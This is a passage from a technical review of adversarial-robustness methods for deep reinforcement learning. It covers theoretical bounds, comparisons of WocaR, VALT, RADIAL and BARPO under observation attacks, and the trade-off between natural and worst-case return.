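The constant has two parts. Changing the action probabilities by a distance D changes the expected reward at that step by at most 2R_max D, which totals at most 2R_max D̄/(1 − γ) over the run. The changed actions also lead to different later states, which adds at most 2γR_max D̄/(1 − γ)². Zhang and colleagues' 2020 version left out the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the first part, and Andam and colleagues corrected it. The 2020 version also used the largest D(s) instead of the average, D̄.

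The bound for RADIAL adds its unclipped objective:

$$G \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{wc}}}\big[A(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{D}$$

The first term measures the loss from taking the attacker's actions and then continuing without an attack, again averaged over the states the policy visits on correct observations. An attack also takes the policy to states it would seldom visit otherwise, and the second term accounts for this. RADIAL's objective reduces the first term and the action-stability penalty reduces the second, so the bound gives a reason to combine them.

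The bound for WocaR has a similar form:

$$G \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big] + 2\alpha\bar{D}$$

### Why the WocaR bound explains little

The WocaR bound follows from the first one in four steps:

1. Start with G ≤ αD̄.
2. Double both sides to get 2G ≤ 2αD̄.
3. Subtract G from both sides to get G ≤ −G + 2αD̄.
4. Replace −G by the worst-case advantage term.

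The last step uses a standard result, the performance difference lemma. It computes the difference between two policies' returns by following the first policy and averaging the advantage of its actions, measured against the second policy. The average divided by 1 − γ is the difference in return. Here the two policies are the same network with and without an attacker, so

$$G = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big]$$

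Andam and colleagues use this argument for a version of the bound that can be estimated from old data during training. They prove the bound itself from a more general inequality, which gives the same formula.

Adding G to both sides of the WocaR bound and dividing by 2 gives back the first bound, so the WocaR bound contains no extra information. Its first term is −G, which falls as the gap grows. The bound therefore can't explain why adding the worst-case term to the action-stability penalty helps, although Andam and colleagues present it as a justification for doing so.

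Another result in their paper gives a better explanation. It compares the worst-case return J_wc of a new policy π with that of the old policy π_k, whose worst-case advantages stay fixed during the update:

$$J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) - J_{\text{wc}}(\pi_k) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big] - c\,\bar{D}_{\pi} - \gamma c\,\bar{D}(\pi,\pi_k)$$

The constant c is twice the largest absolute worst-case advantage, divided by (1 − γ)². The averages are over states that the old policy visits. D̄_π measures how unstable the new policy's actions are, and D̄(π, π_k) measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one.

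The first term rises when the new policy prefers actions with better worst-case outcomes, which WocaR's worst-case term encourages. However, the first term is based on the actions the policy chooses when its observations are correct, and the policy may choose others under attack. The second term subtracts an allowance for that difference, which the action-stability penalty reduces. PPO's clipping helps keep the third term small. The tests in which WocaR did poorly without the penalty fit this account of the penalty's role.

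### The bounds in numbers

The two-path example shows how loose the bounds are. The discount factor is 0.9, the largest absolute reward is 100 and the largest advantage is 110. The attacker can always make the agent swerve at the second step, so D is 1 there and 0 at the first choice. The second step's discounted weight is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so D̄ = 0.09.

| | Narrow path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|
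| True robustness gap | 99 | 4.5 |
| Action-stability bound | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| RADIAL bound | 1,881 | 1,786.5 |
| WocaR bound | 3,501 | 3,595.5 |

All the bounds hold, but the lowest is 18 times the true gap on the narrow path. The action-stability bound does not distinguish between the paths. The WocaR bound is lower for the more dangerous path because its first term subtracts the larger gap.

The state-importance weight leads to a much tighter bound. By the performance difference lemma, the gap depends on how much the attacker's changes to the action probabilities lower the average worst-case action value. A change of size D(s) can lower that average by at most D(s) times the difference between the highest and lowest values. Therefore

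$$G \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D(s)\big(\max_a Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a)-\min_a Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

This gives 0.9 × 110 = 99 on the narrow path and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on the wide one, exactly equal to the actual gaps. The bound also supports Liang and colleagues' weighting, with worst-case action values in place of natural ones. But it requires exact values, and in practice they can only be estimated with a fitted critic.

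A discount factor of 0.99 is common for long tasks. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, the constant α is then 2/0.01² = 20,000 (the uncorrected 2020 formula gives 19,802). Returns lie between −100 and 100, so the gap can never exceed 200. The first bound is therefore informative only if the average distance D̄ is below 200/20,000 = 0.01. The WocaR bound has the same threshold because it is the same bound rearranged.

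Few policies are likely to be that stable. The policy with mean 2x − y has a distance of about 0.24 at a radius of 0.1, which gives a bound of about 4,700. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance stays below 0.01 only if the mean moves by less than about 0.0125, so the radius would have to shrink to about 0.004. The RADIAL bound can be tighter when no single action matters much. If the largest advantage is 0.1, the bound's constant is 1,980, and D̄ can be nearly 0.1 before the second term alone reaches 200.

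The bound is looser for deterministic policies, which designers usually deploy. Two different actions chosen with certainty have a total variation distance of 1, however close they are. In continuous control, almost any change in the observation moves the action slightly, so D̄ is close to 1 and the bound is close to 20,000. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with DDPG, an algorithm that trains deterministic policies, and added Gaussian noise to the actions to make the distance meaningful.

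Some environments come close to the bound, so better algebra would not remove its large constant. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it keeps straight, but a swerve drops it into a pit where it gets −1 at every step, starting with the swerve. If the attacker can cause a swerve with probability p at each step, the gap is 200p/(0.01 + 0.99p). For p = 0.001, the gap is 18.2 and the bound is 20. For p = 0.00005, the gap is 0.995, which is just under the corrected bound of 1 but above the 0.990 given by the 2020 formula, so the correction was necessary. A bound that depends only on the largest reward and the discount factor has to allow for such a pit, even if the real robot could recover from a swerve in one step.

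The training versions of these bounds are looser still, because the batch comes from the old policy. For WocaR, this adds 5α times the average distance between the new and old policies. PPO's clipping allows a move from 50/50 to 60/40 in one batch. That move is a distance of 0.1 and would add 10,000 to the bound. In practice, Andam and colleagues leave such terms out and rely on clipping to keep the policies close.

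The bounds are therefore useful for guiding training, but not for certifying how much reward a policy could lose. Reducing D̄ lowers the upper limit on the gap, even when that limit is far too high to be informative about a particular robot. Earlier methods usually leave the constants out of the training objective, since such large numbers would swamp the ordinary reward. Andam and colleagues estimate them for their constrained algorithms, but rescale the gradient of the bound to the same length as the gradient of the return before each policy update. The size of the bound then affects only how the algorithm adjusts the relative weight of the two gradients.

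## What tests under attack have found

The bounds on the robustness gap are too loose to show how much reward a trained policy could lose, so researchers attack the policy and measure its return. Apart from sampling error, this return is an upper limit on the worst-case return, since the strongest attacker does at least as much damage as any attacker they try. A low return therefore proves that the policy is vulnerable, but a stronger attacker might still reduce a high one.

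Nakanishi and colleagues showed that the algorithm used to train an attacker can greatly change how robust a policy appears. They trained a PPO policy with the action-stability penalty on Walker2d, where it earned 4323 on correct observations. SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained with PPO lowered its return to 3967 at worst, a loss of 8 per cent, and MAD and RS did less damage. When they trained the same two kinds of attacker with SAC, at the same perturbation radius, the return fell to 281, so the policy's worst-case loss is at least 93 per cent.

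This also makes it hard to rank policies. A policy that scores 4,000 under attack may have a lower worst-case return than one that scores 3,000, if the attackers missed its main weakness.

An attack has failed if a policy earns clearly more under it than on correct observations. The rules let an attacker report the true state, so the worst-case return cannot exceed the natural return. In Liang and colleagues' tests on Ant, for example, a policy with the action-stability penalty earned 4292 on correct observations and 4662 under MAD.

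Chance can also make a score too low, because researchers average a limited number of episodes per attacker and report the lowest average. Suppose 100 attackers are equally strong, episode rewards have a standard deviation of 1,000, and each average covers 50 episodes. The lowest average will typically be about 350 below the true mean. With 1,000 episodes per attacker, even the lowest of 2,328 averages would typically be only about 110 below it. Running the attacker with the lowest average again on new episodes would remove this error.

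### The 2022 results for WocaR

Liang and colleagues tested WocaR-PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, at perturbation radii of 0.15, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.15 respectively. Training results vary a lot between runs, so they trained 30 agents with each method and chose one of middling performance. They attacked each chosen agent with random noise, MAD, 30 versions of RS, 100 attackers trained with SA-RL and 100 trained with PA-AD. The table gives each agent's lowest score under any of these attacks.

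| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without protection | −660 | 160 | 804 | −2580 |
| Action-stability penalty (SA-PPO) | 2512 | 856 | 1042 | −1296 |
| RADIAL | 2674 | 1439 | 1395 | 1544 |
| ATLA | 2576 | 1232 | 1224 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3840 | 1529 | 2248 | 2986 |
| WocaR | 4269 | 2390 | 2722 | 3164 |

WocaR had the highest score on every task. Its lead over PA-ATLA, the strongest method that trains a real attacker, was 11 per cent on HalfCheetah, 21 per cent on Walker2d and 6 per cent on Ant. On Hopper it led by 56 per cent under the SA-RL attack, but under PA-AD the two methods were almost level, with WocaR scoring 2579 and PA-ATLA 2521. These figures are for one agent per method, so the smaller differences could change if other agents were chosen.

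In the published figures, PA-ATLA also had more training steps than WocaR on all four tasks. When Liang and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps as WocaR, PA-ATLA's lowest score fell to 3085 on HalfCheetah and 1765 on Ant.

The Walker2d robot moved differently under the two training methods. The PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues saw as a possible sign that it had adapted too closely to one attacker. The WocaR agent lowered its body, which should make a fall less likely under any attack.

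The video game tests compared WocaR-DQN with DQN versions of the stability penalty and RADIAL. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range. Under the PA-AD attack, WocaR-DQN scored highest on all four games. Its lead was large on BankHeist (754, against 508 for RADIAL and 489 for the penalty) and RoadRunner (8239, against 1290 for RADIAL and 5516 for the penalty), and small on Freeway (12.3, against 10.8 for RADIAL and 9.5 for the penalty).

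However, the same WocaR agent earned about 44,000 on RoadRunner without an attack and 38,720 under PGD, which only searches for an observation that disrupts the current action. PA-AD, which plans ahead, removed more than 80 per cent of the agent's reward. The agent was more robust than competing agents but still far from safe at this radius.

Liang and colleagues also removed parts of WocaR-PPO to see what each contributed. Without the state-importance weight, robustness fell on all four simulated robots, and adding the weight to SA-PPO improved that method too. Removing the entire action-stability penalty also lowered WocaR's scores, but on Hopper this version still did better than ATLA and PA-ATLA, which both used a stability penalty. The researchers concluded that the worst-case term is decisive for WocaR's robustness.

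### The 2026 re-test

Andam and colleagues found almost the opposite when they tested the worst-case term alone. They trained policies on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d for 2 million steps each, using the same network for every method and the same perturbation radii as the 2022 study. They then trained 2,328 attackers against each chosen policy, covering 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. Of these attackers, 1,296 were PA-AD, 600 were SA-RL and 432 were RS.

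Each attacker played 1,000 episodes. A full set of attacks on one policy took about 1,382 processor-hours, and the whole evaluation took about 33,000, or nearly four years on a single processor. This computing time helps explain why earlier studies used fewer attackers.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case term alone | −88.8 | 595.9 | 184.9 |
| RADIAL alone | 4028.1 | 858.6 | 543.3 |
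| Action-stability penalty alone | 3795.7 | 1128.5 | 400.9 |
| Worst-case term and penalty | 4396.7 | 1150.7 | 4444.1 |
| RADIAL and penalty | 4613.6 | 1053.6 | 3977.2 |

The table again gives the lowest score across all attacks. Andam and colleagues' own constrained methods, which adjust the weight during training, had the highest score on each task.

Policies trained with the worst-case term alone earned 5,666 on HalfCheetah and 6,403 on Walker2d when observations were correct, but they had almost no protection against attacks. Adding the action-stability penalty raised their lowest scores by more than 4,000 on each task, which fits the earlier explanation of why the penalty is needed.

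Andam and colleagues emphasise how much the penalty adds to the worst-case term. Comparing the combination with the penalty alone is more useful for judging whether WocaR's extra critic is worth training. Adding the worst-case term to the penalty raised the score by about 601 on HalfCheetah, 22 on Hopper and 4,043 on Walker2d. The gain on Hopper was not statistically distinguishable from chance. On Walker2d, both parts failed alone but worked well together.

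RADIAL assumes that later observations will be correct, while the worst-case term accounts for later attacks. If planning for later attacks were important on these tasks, the worst-case term should have had a clear advantage. With the penalty added to both, the worst-case term scored 467 more than RADIAL on Walker2d and 97 more on Hopper, but 217 less on HalfCheetah. The results may be mixed because these robots seldom face a choice like the one between the narrow and wide paths.

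#### What the averages leave out

Andam and colleagues report interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes and average the rest. This reduces the influence of unusual episodes but can hide occasional severe failures. Suppose an attack makes a robot fall and earn nothing in a fifth of its episodes, and it earns 4,500 in each of the others. The interquartile mean is 4,500, while the ordinary mean is 3,600.

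The worst-case value is based on the ordinary mean, so an interquartile mean is not strictly an upper limit on the worst-case return. An interquartile mean covers half of the episodes, so it differs from the ordinary mean by at most one standard deviation, and the standard deviations are published.

On Walker2d, the worst-case term alone had a standard deviation of 1,907 under the attack with the lowest score, so its ordinary mean under that attack was at most about 2,090. The combination had a standard deviation of 842 and an ordinary mean of at least about 3,600, so the penalty's benefit on Walker2d is not an effect of the averaging.

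### Why the two studies may disagree

In the 2022 tests on Hopper, PA-ATLA's lowest score was 1,529 and ATLA's was 1,232. If the ablation used the same agents, the worst-case term without the penalty probably scored above 1,500. Andam and colleagues measured only 595.9.

The type of average does not explain this. Their standard deviation was 499, so the ordinary mean was at most about 1,095.

The number of attackers could explain part of it. Liang and colleagues used 230 trained attackers across RS, SA-RL and PA-AD, about a tenth as many as the re-test used. A group of 100 attackers would miss a weakness about 90 per cent of the time if one attacker in 1,000 could find it, but less than 1 per cent of the time if one in 20 could. The 2026 results give only the lowest score for each kind of attack, so they do not show how rare the successful attackers were. But all three kinds brought the Hopper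 policy's score below 800, so it is less likely that only a few attackers could find the weakness. The 2022 attackers were also strong enough to reduce an unprotected Hopper policy's score to 160.

The final choice of agents should have raised the 2026 scores, because Andam and colleagues reported the agent that did best under attack, whereas the 2022 study reported a middling one. But Andam and colleagues had first selected agents by natural return and used 40 RS attackers to discard weak ones. Selecting by natural return may have removed agents whose robustness came at the expense of ordinary reward. Such agents would be common if the worst-case term had a strong effect.

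Tuning may matter more. Liang and colleagues raised the worst-case weight to 0.8 on Hopper, and the re-test tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Because programs scale rewards and advantages differently, a weight of 0.8 might dominate training in one study and have little effect in the other. The re-test's high natural returns are consistent with a weak effect but do not prove it.

The networks also differed. Liang and colleagues describe WocaR's policy as an LSTM, while Andam and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers and no memory. A policy with memory can compare a suspicious observation with earlier ones, so it may be more stable even without a penalty. It may also be harder to test, because an attacker that uses only the current state has no access to the policy's memory and may miss the most harmful sequence of false observations. Memory could therefore have made the 2022 WocaR policy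 more robust, or only improved its test results.

The 2022 claim was that the worst-case term alone did better than attacker-based training. The re-test did not include the attacker-based methods ATLA and PA-ATLA. If those methods had also fallen below 596 when tested against 2,328 attackers, the 2022 ranking could still be correct, even though the scores would be much lower than first reported.

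Neither study changed the network while keeping the program and attackers the same, so it is unclear how much each difference matters. Training both the LSTM and the memoryless network in each program, without the penalty, would separate the effect of memory from that of tuning. Testing the LSTM against an attacker with access to its memory would then show whether memory gives real protection.

### VALT and another test of WocaR

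Nakanishi and colleagues tested two versions of VALT, the method that calculates a virtual attacker from the policy's critic. VALT-SOFT uses the soft attacker, which spreads its probability over many false observations. VALT-EPS mixes random observations from the box with the most harmful one that a gradient search finds.

The tests used the same four tasks and perturbation radii as the 2022 study. Each attack ran for 20 episodes against the agent from the median training seed. The attacks included random noise, MAD, RS, a gradient attack on the critic, and SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained with both PPO and SAC. The table gives the lowest score across all attacks.

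| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with stability penalty | 2839 | 1528 | 281 | 3196 |
| PA-ATLA | 3235 | 1020 | 1625 | 2700 |
| WocaR-PPO | 1566 | 1575 | 3791 | −637 |
| SAC without protection | −51 | 2979 | 337 | −1953 |
| SAC with stability penalty | 2026 | 2947 | 5180 | 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 4647 | 3212 | 3442 | 1487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3584 | 2986 | 4981 | 2757 |

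Both versions of VALT beat WocaR-PPO on three of the four tasks, and VALT-SOFT also beat it on the fourth. Both versions also needed fewer environment steps. On HalfCheetah, for example, VALT trained for 1 million steps and WocaR-PPO for 2 million.

Part of this advantage comes from SAC. On Hopper, unprotected SAC scored 2979, almost as much as VALT-SOFT and far more than WocaR-PPO. A fairer comparison would add WocaR's methods to SAC. Nakanishi and colleagues tried this, but the combination did not perform consistently across the four tasks.

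VALT's lead over the simple stability penalty is also less consistent. SAC with the penalty scored 5180 on Walker2d, compared with 4981 for VALT-SOFT, and PPO with the penalty scored 3196 on Ant, compared with 2757 for VALT-SOFT. These differences may be due to chance, because with only 20 episodes per attack, VALT-SOFT's averages have standard errors of about 350 on Walker2d and 290 on Ant. The clearest evidence for VALT-EPS is on HalfCheetah, where it scored more than twice as high as SAC with the penalty.

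The VALT policies on Walker2d were trained without the stability penalty, unlike those on the other three tasks. VALT-SOFT's lowest score there was still 4981, compared with 337 for unprotected SAC. This is probably because VALT trains the policy on the false observations its virtual attacker produces, which directly changes what the policy does when it is misled. WocaR's worst-case term does not do this, so WocaR relies more on the penalty.

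Nakanishi and colleagues also trained SAC against a real PPO attacker, as ATLA does with PPO. On HalfCheetah this took 6 million steps. The simple gradient attack on the policy's critic produced the lowest score, 1823, while the attackers trained for the final test never brought it below 2052. A learned attacker can therefore miss a weakness that a much simpler attack finds. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that training a policy and a real attacker together is hard to balance, and that VALT's softer attacker makes training more stable.

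#### One method, three sets of scores

WocaR-PPO with its stability penalty has now gone through three tests with very different results:

| Test | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 4269 | 2390 | 2722 | 3164 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues | 1566 | 1575 | 3791 | −637 |
| Andam and colleagues | 4397 | 1151 | 4444 | not tested |

Using more attackers did not always lower scores. The 2026 re-test used about ten times as many trained attackers as the 2022 study but found higher scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, possibly because it selected the most robust agent.

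The algorithm used to train the attackers also affected the scores. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests on Ant, WocaR-PPO scored 896 against PPO-trained attackers and −637 against SAC-trained ones. On HalfCheetah, it scored 2630 and 1566, respectively. The other two studies trained their PA-AD attackers with PPO, so SAC-trained attackers might have produced lower scores there too.

These differences make a small gap between methods poor evidence that one is better, especially when each score comes from one trained agent. The large gain from adding the penalty on HalfCheetah and Walker2d is more convincing because one study tested agents with and without the penalty against the same attackers.

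### Attacks that keep the reward high

All these tests measure lost reward, but an attack can make a policy dangerous without lowering its reward. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* studies tasks with a separate safety cost, such as a penalty for each collision. The designer wants the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit.

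Suppose a delivery robot starts on the left or right of a yard with equal chance. From either side, a fast route earns 10 and has a safety cost of 1, while a slow route earns 8 and has no safety cost. The designer allows an average safety cost of 0.5. A policy that takes the fast route from the left and the slow route from the right earns 9 on average and exactly meets the limit.

If an attacker can make the robot misread its starting side, the results are:

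| Attack | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.5 |
| Always report the right side | 8 | 0 |
| Always report the left side | 10 | 1 |

The attacker that minimises reward makes the robot safer, because the robot then always takes the slow route. A test based on reward would give a worst-case return of 8, only 1 below the natural return. The attacker that breaks the safety limit raises the reward to 10, so anyone watching only the reward would think the robot had improved.

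The 2022 paper calls an attack effective if it raises the cost and stealthy if it does not lower the reward. It proves that an attack that maximises reward is both effective and stealthy against an optimal safe policy, provided the perturbation radius is large enough for the attacker to raise the reward. In the proof, the robot under attack behaves like some other policy. If that policy earns more reward than the best safe policy, it must break the cost limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more.

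The best safe policy is also easy to push over its cost limit. The paper shows that when unsafe behaviour earns more reward, an optimal policy uses its whole cost allowance, as the delivery robot does, so any increase in cost breaks the limit. A designer can leave some of the allowance unused as protection, but the policy then earns less reward.

The action-stability penalty can help with safety because it doesn't depend on reward. The paper limits the extra cost that an attack on one step can cause to

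$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_{\max} + \frac{\gamma C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here L measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, p_s is the highest probability that any action leads directly from the current state to an unsafe one, and C_max is the largest cost of a single step. Making the policy more stable lowers L and therefore the limit on the extra cost. Staying away from unsafe states lowers p_s.

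This bound, like those on lost reward, is loose over long runs. With Lε = 0.01, p_s = 0.1, C_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, it allows an extra cost of about 2 from a single false observation.

WocaR's worst-case critic would not detect the attack on the delivery robot, because it predicts only reward. A designer would need a separate critic to estimate the highest cost an attacker can inflict, and would need to test the policy against attackers that maximise cost or reward. *TCRL* estimates this kind of worst-case cost. The 2022 paper instead trains policies on the false observations that its cost-maximising and reward-maximising attackers produce, and reports that these policies keep to their safety limits better under attack.

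## How much ordinary reward to give up for a higher floor

A policy that is robust to attack often earns less when its observations are correct. In WocaR, the designer controls this trade-off through w, the weight on the worst-case term. Liang and colleagues trained WocaR with several weights and report that the weight affected both return without attack and robustness, and that WocaR still outperformed the other robust methods.

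### The weight as an exchange rate

On the narrow and wide paths, changing w can only switch the agent from one path to the other. Many tasks offer a range of compromises. Suppose a robot drives along a cliff, and training chooses its distance x from the edge in metres. Keeping further away makes the route longer, so the natural return is 10 − x. The strongest attacker can cost the robot a further 16/x, which grows as the edge gets closer. Training then maximises

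$$(10 - x) + w\left(10 - x - \frac{16}{x}\right)$$

The slope is zero at x = 4√(w/(1 + w)), which gives:

| Weight w | Distance from the edge | Natural return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.33 | 8.67 | −3.33 |
| 1/3 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.67 | 7.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 6.54 | 1.92 |

At each of these distances, giving up a little more natural return would raise the worst-case return by 1/w times as much. A designer who would give up one point of natural return only for at least five points of worst-case return should therefore set w to 0.2. The farther the robot moves from the edge, the less worst-case return it gains for each point of natural return it gives up. Raising w from 1/8 to 1/3 lowers the natural return by 0.67 points and raises the worst case by 3.33, while raising it from 0.8 to 3 lowers the natural return by about 0.8 and raises the worst case by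 only about 0.6. Beyond 4 metres both returns fall, so no weight makes a longer distance optimal.

In a real implementation, scaling rewards and advantages changes this exchange rate. The calculation also assumes that training finds the best policy for each weight, which it often doesn't.

In the re-test by Andam and colleagues, adding the action-stability penalty to the worst-case term on HalfCheetah made the policy far more robust but lowered natural return from 5,666 to 4,786, which is an ordinary trade-off. Adding the same penalty to RADIAL improved both robustness and natural return, which rose from 4,054 to 5,272. On Walker2d, adding it to RADIAL also improved both. RADIAL alone had settled on policies that were worse on both measures, so it had given up natural return without gaining robustness.

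### Where ordinary and robust training settle

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue that robust training often loses reward in this way. They compare ordinary PPO with adversarially robust policy optimization (ARPO), a version that maximises return under the strongest attacker that training can find. They report the median of 17 training runs, tested against random noise, an attack on the critic, MAD, RS, SA-RL and PA-AD.

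| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, natural return | 3081 | 4662 | 5048 | 5381 |
| ARPO, natural return | 2101 | 2095 | 1412 | 1709 |
| PPO, lowest attacked return | 79 | 336 | −213 | −3107 |
| ARPO, lowest attacked return | 1001 | 1270 | 1079 | 1648 |

ARPO's policies lost much less reward under attack, but their natural returns were already 32 to 72 per cent below PPO's.

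Both kinds of training follow a gradient, so both can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would be much better. Li and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions, that ARPO approaches such a policy about as fast as ordinary training does, with a remaining error that depends on how precisely the algorithm solves the attacker's problem. They do not prove that the policy it approaches is a good one.

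They explain ARPO's low returns by writing the worst-case return as the natural return minus the robustness gap. The gap is small for a stable policy, so ARPO's objective is close to the ordinary one there, but it is large for a fragile policy, so a local maximum of the ordinary objective can become a deep local minimum of ARPO's. If fragile policies surround a stable but poor one, any small change to the poor policy lowers ARPO's objective, and training stays there.

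### A trap with two states

Li and colleagues construct a small example that can be read as a robot on a hill. At each step the robot can push or coast. At the top its reward is 0.5 either way, but it stays there with probability 0.8 if it pushes and 0.01 if it coasts. At the bottom, pushing gives a reward of −0.45 and reaches the top with probability 0.3, while coasting gives −0.1 and reaches the top with probability 0.01. The discount factor is 0.9, each run is equally likely to start at the top or the bottom, and the attacker can report either position to the robot.

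The best policy always pushes. Its value is 1.03, and the attacker can't lower it because the policy does the same thing on every observation. Always coasting is also safe from attack, but its value is only −0.65.

Under ordinary training, a policy that always coasts can improve by first learning to push when it observes the top. Pushing only then gives it a natural value of about 0.23. If it also learns to push at the bottom, it becomes the best policy.

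Against this intermediate policy, the attacker reports the bottom when the robot is at the top and the top when it is at the bottom. The robot then coasts at the top and pushes at the bottom, which has a value of −2.09, the lowest of any policy.

Pushing with the same probability on both observations avoids this danger, but the value at first falls, from −0.65 to about −0.94 when the robot pushes a third of the time, because the robot loses reward by pushing at the bottom and still coasts away from the top too often. The value rises above its starting level only when the robot pushes more than about 63 per cent of the time. ARPO's updates are too small to cross this range, so it stays with coasting. Li and colleagues report that about a third of starting policies end at a poor policy of this kind.

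### How BARPO changes the attacker

BARPO (bilevel ARPO) keeps the attacker in training but changes its aim. ARPO's attacker looks for the observation that lowers the return most, whereas BARPO's looks for the one that changes the policy's action probabilities most:

$$\max_\theta J(\pi_\theta \circ \nu), \qquad \nu(s) = \arg\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \hat{s})\big)$$

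Here J is the expected return, and π_θ ∘ ν is the policy acting on the attacker's observations. The problem is "bilevel" because it nests one problem inside another, with the attacker's choice depending on the policy being trained. The attacker is essentially MAD. SA-PPO uses the same search to compute a penalty, while BARPO trains the policy on the reward it gets after acting on the false observations.

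On the hill, this attacker always misreports the position if the policy responds differently to the two observations. BARPO's objective is therefore the ordinary one with the two observations swapped. A policy that always coasts can improve by pushing when it observes the bottom, because it is actually at the top. Always coasting is therefore no longer a trap, and always pushing is still the best policy.

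Li and colleagues support the change in the attacker's objective with a lower bound on the harm an attack does. If an attacker searches for low returns with small enough gradient steps, and the policy changes only slightly as a result, the loss in value is at least roughly proportional to the divergence between the action probabilities. But the bound only covers attacks found this way. BARPO's attacker searches for high divergence instead, and the largest change in the policy may be harmless. The bound therefore makes the substitute objective plausible but does not show that it finds harmful attacks.

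The practical version, BAR-PPO, searches for the false observation with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and treats the result as fixed while updating the policy. It also adds the ordinary PPO objective with its own weight, which the researchers call guidance.

| Lowest attacked return (natural return) | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-stability penalty | 1286 (3518) | 997 (4875) | 1443 (4780) | 2355 (5367) |
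| RADIAL | 993 (3254) | 426 (2531) | 1327 (4739) | 2364 (4358) |
| WocaR | 1171 (3629) | 1064 (4226) | 2270 (4723) | 1830 (4069) |
| BAR-PPO | 1340 (3684) | 2699 (4732) | 3181 (4837) | 2825 (5024) |

On every task, BAR-PPO's lowest return under attack was higher than that of any other method. Its lead on Hopper was only 4 per cent, which could easily be chance with 50 episodes per attack. WocaR scored 1064 on Walker2d, far below its 2722 to 4444 in the three earlier tests, so the ranking might change with another training program.

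The new attacker is useful by itself. Without guidance, BARPO's natural returns were 75 per cent higher than ARPO's on Hopper, 104 per cent on Walker2d, 156 per cent on HalfCheetah and 113 per cent on Ant. Its lowest attacked returns were also higher, by 4 per cent on Hopper, 173 per cent on Walker2d, 209 per cent on HalfCheetah and 61 per cent on Ant.

Giving ARPO the same guidance recovered most of its natural return. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, BAR-PPO's natural return was 0.4, 3.2 and 6.8 per cent below guided ARPO's, but its lowest returns under attack were 19, 193 and 138 per cent higher. This suggests that guidance from ordinary PPO can restore natural return even when training uses the strongest attacker, while the milder attacker matters more for robustness.

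Guidance also brings back an ordinary trade-off. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, it raised BARPO's natural return but lowered its robustness in the worst attack.

### Does the trade-off lie in the task or in the optimisation?

In some tasks, no training method could avoid the trade-off. This is true of Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment, where the best ordinary policy takes different actions in states whose observations the attacker can swap. A robot faces the same problem if it must go straight at one step and turn at a bend on the next, but its position sensor cannot reliably distinguish the two places.

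Li and colleagues instead assume, as *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* does, that no allowed false observation changes the best action. Under this assumption, robust training gives up natural return only when the search fails to find the best policy. The hill meets the assumption because pushing is best in both positions.

The condition is hard to satisfy exactly in continuous control. The best force at a robot's knee usually changes a little with the knee's angle, so even a small error in the measured angle makes a slightly different force look best. Using that force may barely reduce the reward while the robot is running steadily, but could make it fall when it is already off balance.

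The experiments suggest that ARPO's low ordinary reward comes from its optimisation. On Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, BAR-PPO earned more under its most damaging attack than ARPO earned with correct observations. Because the tasks and radii were the same, policies far better than ARPO's were available.

The experiments don't show that the trade-off would vanish with a perfect search. BAR-PPO still lost between 34 and 64 per cent of its natural return under attack. If the two goals were fully compatible, some policy would earn as much as the best ordinary policy and lose nothing under attack. Researchers have not found one on these tasks, and the remaining loss could come from either the task or the search.

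### From a weight to a required minimum

A designer may find it easier to say how much reward a robot must keep under attack than to choose an exchange rate. Andam and colleagues therefore turn the worst-case return into a constraint:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) \ge d$$

where J is the natural return, J_wc is the worst-case return and d is the required minimum. The standard way to solve such a problem is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that cannot be negative, and solve

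$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[J(\pi) + \lambda\,(J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) - d)\big]$$

If a policy falls short of the minimum, the bracket containing d is negative, and a large λ can make the whole expression as low as we like. Such a policy can't maximise the expression if another policy meets the minimum. For a policy that meets the minimum, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the natural return. The policy that maximises this lowest value is therefore the one with the highest natural return among those that meet the minimum.

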